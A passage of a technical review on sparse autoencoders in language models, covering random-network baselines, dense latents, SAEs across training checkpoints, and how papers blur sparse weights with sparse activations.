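| Control | Fresh noise at every position | Trained |

An embedding is the vector with which a model represents a token at its input. The new random values were Gaussian, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replaced. In the control, the same token had a different embedding each time it occurred, so the network could not recognise it. (The fourth version also kept the trained output matrix.)

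For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the stream's dimensions, and k was 32. Results were similar with k = 16 and with other dictionary sizes.

They then scored 100 latents per SAE on how well a language model could explain them. The model described when a latent was active, then judged from the description whether marked tokens had activated it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

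In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random networks did worse in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The random networks were also generally closer to the trained network than to the control in explained variance and in the similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The step-0 networks differed more from the trained ones than the re-randomised networks did, especially in the L1 norm of the codes. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because only re-randomisation preserved the scale of the trained weights.

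Trained and random networks did differ on one measure, the entropy of each latent's activations across different tokens, which is higher when the activations are spread more widely. A latent that fires only on "century" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there responded to more abstract properties. In random networks it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

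Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average explanation score does not show that an SAE has found features the network learned, but they don't rule out that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They recommend using random networks as a routine baseline.

Heap and colleagues set k themselves, so the experiment could not have found a difference in L0. But at the same L0, SAEs reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. The step-0 networks had received no training, and the fully re-randomised ones kept only the mean and variance of each trained matrix. Finding a sparse, explainable code in a trained network is therefore not evidence that gradient descent has an implicit bias toward sparse features. The results were similar but not identical, so training may still have some effect.

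### Sparsity from the text and from the SAE

Text is sparse in that each position contains exactly one token. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs for its 160-million-parameter model had 49,152 latents. An SAE could therefore give almost every token its own latent and, with an L0 of 1, reconstruct the part of the activation that depends only on the current token. The control's noisy inputs remove this possibility. Its poor results, despite its trained weights, suggest that recognisable tokens matter a great deal, although training had not prepared the network for such inputs.

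Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why random weights would preserve a sparse code. If x = Dz, multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

If an input is Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a sparse code, a linear layer with weights W changes the dictionary from D to WD but leaves the code the same. ReLU layers complicate this and may add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed dense Gaussian vectors through a random two-layer ReLU network, SAEs could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs had a sparse code. They leave open whether sparsity preserved from the inputs or sparsity added by the network explains their results with transformers.

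The SAE itself also contributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One version had random dictionary directions that never changed. Another had a random encoder, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each latent fired. A third let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. That is a tight limit in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

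| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One experiment used synthetic data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none. So even when the true code is sparse, an SAE can reconstruct much of the data using directions that don't match the true features.

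### Abstractness and causal role

Defenders of SAEs can argue that average scores are too crude, and that trained networks have features that random ones lack. The entropy measure supports this, but entropy alone does not measure abstractness, because it was consistently high in the control, where latents fired on many tokens without any describable pattern. A latent is evidence of an abstract feature only if it fires on many tokens and has an accurate explanation.

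Heap and colleagues also report a contrary result from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that in language, unlike in chess, meaningful concepts tend to be rare in the data already.

Causal tests ask whether the network uses a feature. A random network makes very poor predictions with or without the SAE, so the damage done by an SAE's reconstruction is informative only for a trained one. The editing scores above suggest caution even there, since partly random SAEs did equally well. Stronger evidence comes from Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, who identified 51 latents in Pythia-160M that persisted through most of training. Removing them all at once raised the model's loss by 0.90. Removing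 52 other latents that fired about as often had no clear effect. (In Pythia-410M the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.24.)

The two groups in this comparison differ in causal role but not much in how often they fire. A measure of causal role may therefore separate learned features from accidental ones without showing that the learned ones are sparser. The most important latents also need not be the most explainable. Nearly all of the damage in Pythia-160M came from 19 of the 51 latents, mostly hard-to-describe ones for character fragments and encoding errors.

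Abstractness could even make features less sparse. In a random network, one latent for "Canada" might reconstruct most of the activation at that token. A trained network might also represent that the word is a noun, names a country and begins with C. Each of these properties applies to many more tokens than "Canada" does, and a single token can have several of them.

### Latents that are active much of the time

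Some latents in trained networks are dense, firing on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether these latents come from the network or from the way SAEs are trained. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the network's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents, but dense latents appeared again when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of latents that fire less often. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and it suggests that dense latents reflect particular directions in the activations.

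Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latent activations cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely zero, one or the other is active on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track position in a sentence, paragraph or document, and others that distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words. In the final layers, some regulate how confident the model's predictions are, and some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Layer 25 had 21 of these letter-promoting latents, about a fifth of its dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents in the layer, with more than ten of them active on the average token.

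A few dense latents are compatible with the SAE premise, but they count against the stronger claim that every feature is rare. The latents for confidence and initial letters affect predictions in an organised way, so training probably creates some dense features along with sparse ones. However, Sun and colleagues did not study an untrained network, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

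### Sparse autoencoders across training

Fitting SAEs to checkpoints of the same model, which are copies of its weights saved during training, comes closest to directly testing whether training makes features sparser. The architecture and text stay the same while the weights change. Step 0 is the untrained baseline, and later checkpoints show when a change occurs and whether it lasts.

Some variation comes from the SAEs themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. A feature that seems to disappear between two checkpoints may therefore still be in the network and be missing only from the later SAE.

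Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, reduced this problem by initializing each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE. They studied Pythia models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two sizes of GPT-2. For each latent, they took the 25 inputs that activated it most strongly at the end of training and measured how similar the network's activations on those inputs were at each earlier checkpoint, compared with random inputs. Latents for single tokens existed at step 0, with similarity usually high from the start, while latents for broader concepts formed gradually, with similarity rising slowly during training.

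This agrees with the entropy results of Heap and colleagues, but it describes what latents respond to, not how many are active. Xu and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so their L0 could change, but they used it to check the quality of their SAEs rather than to compare checkpoints. Such a comparison would also have to correct for the size of the activations, because under a fixed L1 penalty, smaller activations lead to more zeros even if the underlying features are just as common. In layer 2 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues measured an average activation length of 30.8 at step 10,000 and 13.6 at the end of training.

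Stecher and colleagues trained separate TopK SAEs with k = 32 at seven checkpoints, including step 0, in four layers of two Pythia models. They counted a latent as active if it fired on at least 0.5% of 20,000 token positions. In Pythia-160M, the number of active latents across the four layers fell from 3,327 at step 0 to 2,408 at the last checkpoint. At most 32 latents fire per token in each layer, so 32 divided by a layer's count is an upper limit on the average firing rate of its active latents.

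| Layer | Active latents, step 0 | Active latents, end | Highest average firing rate, step 0 | Highest average firing rate, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,074 | 908 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 858 | 790 | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 8 | 725 | 673 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 670 | 37 | 4.8% | 86% |

In the first three layers, the fall in active latents has two opposite possible explanations. The SAE may use fewer latents more often, or more latents may now fire too rarely to reach the 0.5% threshold. The counts don't distinguish between these. In layer 11, Stecher and colleagues found that the same small set of latents fired throughout the text, so the latents there became denser. Ten times as much SAE training raised the number of active latents only from 37 to 38.

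Layer 11 also shows that a low L0 doesn't guarantee a useful reconstruction. The SAE's code had at most 32 active latents out of 49,152, but replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing them with their average.

Reconstruction error at a fixed k would be a better measure, but it too can change for reasons other than sparsity. Stecher and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of dimensions over which their variance is spread. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, it fell from 160 at step 10,000 to 6 at the end of training. If all the variance lay in six dimensions, a dictionary with two opposite directions for each would reconstruct every vector with at most six active latents, however dense the network's features were. The error would also fall if features became more correlated during training, as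 the example with features A and B shows.

L0 can also depend on whether training checkpoints share a dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies SAEs to Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activations into predictions, so its codes describe weights rather than activations on an input. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints needed a much higher L0 than a single dictionary shared by all of them. An SAE trained only on the final checkpoint reconstructed the early ones poorly.

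To test directly whether training makes features sparser, researchers would have to vary k at every checkpoint, scale the activations to the same size, and compare the error curves with those at step 0. They would also need to compare each checkpoint with Gaussian data of the same covariance, which has the same rank and linear correlations but no sparse features. If training does make features sparser, the advantage of the real activations over the Gaussian data at low k should grow between step 0 and the end of training.

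## How papers use the word sparse

None of these studies directly measures whether training makes features sparser, so what readers believe about it depends partly on how authors describe related results. One complaint is that authors routinely treat sparse weights and sparse activations as the same thing. This complaint covers three practices, the first of which is legitimate: an author may openly suggest that a result about weights has a counterpart for activations. An author may also prove something about weights but describe it in words that suggest activations, which can mislead a hasty reader. The more serious problem is citing a theorem about weights as if it explained sparse activations, because this gives readers a false reason to believe a claim about activations.

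### An analogy marked as a conjecture

In the abstract of their paper on large step sizes, Andriushchenko and colleagues write that training is biased "toward sparse predictors", and in the next sentence that it can "find sparse representations". In the diagonal linear networks that the proof covers, a sparse predictor has few nonzero coefficients uᵢvᵢ. A sparse representation has few neurons active on a given input. Someone who reads only the abstract could mistake these for the same result.

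In the rest of their paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly distinguish sparse parameters from sparse feature activations. They define features as sparser when only a few distinct ones are active on a given input. They credit Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues with the proof for diagonal networks, and label the extension to other networks a conjecture in its heading.

Two passages use "sparse" less carefully. In the first, the paper reports that a longer large-step phase "leads to sparser features" in every type of network tested. For diagonal networks, the evidence is a fall in the number of nonzero coefficients. For ReLU networks, it is a fall in the share of neurons that are active and distinct. The same label therefore covers both weights and activations. The second passage, on earlier work, moves within a few lines from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns small subnetworks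 that train well on their own, to the sparsity of ReLU activations.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, the word "feature" may cause more confusion than "sparse". It can mean an entry of the input, the gradient of a prediction with respect to the parameters, or a neuron's activation. None of these is a direction in an SAE's dictionary, but an interpretability researcher who saw only the title might think that the paper derives the SAE premise from training.

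### What "active" means

Jacobs and Montúfar write in their abstract that different training rules lead to representations "ranging from sparse to dense neuron activations". Their theorem is about how many neurons have nonzero weights, so they prove less than this phrase suggests.

The paper also uses the terms "active weights" and "active parameters". A weight cannot be active on one input and inactive on another, so "active" here must mean nonzero. "Feature learning" means that the weights into the neurons move far from their random starting values. The "representations" plotted in the paper are weights too, so "sparse feature learning" here means training that ends with few neurons in use.

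Even on a literal reading, the part of the abstract's phrase about the hyperbolic rule is defensible. The paper's networks have no biases, so a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero has zero activation on every input. If the hyperbolic rule shrinks the incoming weights of 97 of 100 neurons to zero, at most 3% of the activations can be nonzero on any input. The part about the third-power rule does not follow, because that rule could keep all 100 neurons in use while each fires on only 3% of inputs, and the average input would still activate only three. Supporting the whole phrase would require counting the nonzero activations per input under each rule.

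### A proof listed as an explanation

Peng and colleagues come closest to citing a theorem for something it does not state. Their 2026 paper on flat minima has a table comparing explanations of activation sparsity by the assumptions they require. One earlier explanation covers a single training step, another needs sharpness-aware minimisation, and a third needs Gaussian noise. For the last, which applies to two-layer diagonal networks, they cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose paper they describe as proving "sparsity on diagonal 2-layer MLPs".

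The claim lost detail as it passed from paper to paper. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved a result about coefficients. Andriushchenko and colleagues described it as being about sparse predictors and conjectured a similar effect on activations. Peng and colleagues, comparing explanations for sparse activations, shortened this to "sparsity" and credited the proof to Andriushchenko and colleagues, who had cited it. But they kept the warning that the claim is conjectural for general networks.

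The entry is defensible because Peng and colleagues define a layer's activation sparsity on an input as the number of its nonzero activations, and a diagonal network can be sparse by that definition. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiment with 200 input variables, hidden unit i computes vᵢxᵢ, and the output layer multiplies this by uᵢ. If training leaves 20 units with nonzero weights, at most 20 of the 200 activations are nonzero on any input.

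A zero coefficient alone does not guarantee an inactive unit, because uᵢ could be zero while vᵢ is not. But applying the earlier finite-step calculation to uᵢ + vᵢ and uᵢ − vᵢ shows that persistent noise brings the two weights to the same magnitude, so both go to zero when their product does.

In diagonal networks, sparse weights give sparse activations, but the same 180 units are inactive on every input. In the T5 model that Li and colleagues studied, every neuron in the first block fired on some token. A proof that most units die therefore does not explain why neurons that remain in use fire so rarely. Peng and colleagues' definition counts the nonzero entries in one row of the activation table, so it gives the same number in both cases.

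Removing the entry would not affect their own theorems. It would even help their argument that the existing explanations cover too little.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Peng and colleagues overstate a source, though they don't confuse weights with activations there. They write in their abstract that existing works have "shown" that activation sparsity comes from implicit bias and not from the data or from fitting it. They credit Li and colleagues with ruling out the alternatives, but Li and colleagues offered training dynamics only as a possible explanation.

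### Authors who keep the terms apart

Other authors distinguish the kinds of sparsity explicitly, as Gao does in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In their explanation of SAEs, Barez and colleagues warn that although few features are active on a given token, the hidden state itself is not necessarily sparse.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) concerns both feature sparsity and weight sparsity. The inputs to its toy models have sparse features. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature, and the researchers found that training the models to reach a different minimum of the loss can make neurons more monosemantic without raising the loss. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases, so the researchers started training with negative biases to reach them. They also tried making the weights sparse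 to save computation, but performance fell significantly for a comparable amount of compute.

Implicit bias concerns which minimum training reaches. Here, the minimum affected how features lined up with neurons but not how sparse the features were, because their sparsity came from the inputs.

### What papers on sparse autoencoders cite

A more serious criticism would be that interpretability researchers use implicit-bias theorems to justify the SAE premise. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv, which paired implicit bias with SAEs, superposition or polysemanticity, returned 30 papers, and a check of these found no example. This is weak evidence that no examples exist, because the check covered the full text of only one paper and selected passages of the rest. It also excluded blog and forum posts, where interpretability researchers publish much of their discussion.

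The reasons these passages give for the premise come from other sources. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, treats sparsity as part of the superposition hypothesis and cites Elhage et al. and Arora et al. (2018). *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) bases SAE design on superposition and on the hypothesis that activations are linear combinations of vectors. It cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to explain why a layer has room for so many nearly orthogonal directions, but the lemma is a geometric result that does not depend on training a network.

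In its discussion of SAEs, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, attributes the choice of a sparse coordinate system to the data distribution rather than to implicit bias. It offers a sparse recovery theorem based on incoherence in support, but warns that the theorem assumes a known dictionary.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats sparsity as a property of the features' distribution. It describes a 2022 calculation by Scherlis and colleagues for a toy model with a quadratic nonlinearity, in which features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3. For example, a feature that is active on a share p of inputs, and equals 1 or −1 with equal probability when active, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it exceeds the threshold if it is active on less than a third of inputs. Shi and colleagues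 note that the calculation describes the best solution, not whether training reaches it.

Shi and colleagues also cite a 2024 result about training from Lecomte and colleagues, who studied layers with enough neurons to give every feature its own direction. Even in these layers, random starting weights can draw several features toward the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can keep them there. Shi and colleagues use this result to explain why one neuron may respond to several features. They do not use it to explain why features are rarely active, which would be an easy mistake to make.

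The nearest match in the search was *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which uses an implicit-bias theorem to argue that language models come to represent concepts as directions. Under this theorem, when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on data it can separate, the classifier's direction converges to the one with the largest margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

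SAEs rely on that claim too, but it is separate from the claim that few directions are active at once. A model could represent every concept as a direction and have all of them active on every input. The theorem does not imply that any weights will be zero either. With one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative example at (−2, −1), the largest margin comes from weights proportional to (2, 1), which has no zeros. The paper uses the theorem correctly, because it cites it for linearity and does not extend it to sparsity.

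### Whether the confusion is routine

The cases of Andriushchenko, Jacobs and Peng show that authors sometimes blur the difference between sparse weights and sparse activations, but not how often. They are also not a random sample, since they were examined because of their wording. The search doesn't show that misapplied citations are rare, either. Even if the 30 papers had been a random sample and a full reading of each had found none, the true rate could still plausibly be almost 10%. This evidence therefore doesn't justify the word "routinely", and the search found no cases for the SAE premise.

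To measure how often papers move from one kind of sparsity to the other, researchers could draw 200 papers at random from each of two lists. The first list would contain papers that cite a theorem about sparse implicit bias, such as the one by Woodworth and colleagues, and also discuss activations. The second would contain papers that use SAEs and give a reason for expecting sparse features. Two people would read every paper independently and record, for each relevant citation, which kind of sparsity the author is writing about, which kind the theorem is about, and whether the author marks the step between them as a conjecture.

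They would also need a rule for cases like the table of Peng and colleagues, where the theorem fits the paper's definition of activation sparsity but not the behaviour the paper tries to explain. If 10 of 200 papers misapplied a theorem, the estimated rate would be 5% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 9%). The two lists could give quite different rates, because theorists might often describe their results in terms of activations even if SAE researchers never cite those results.
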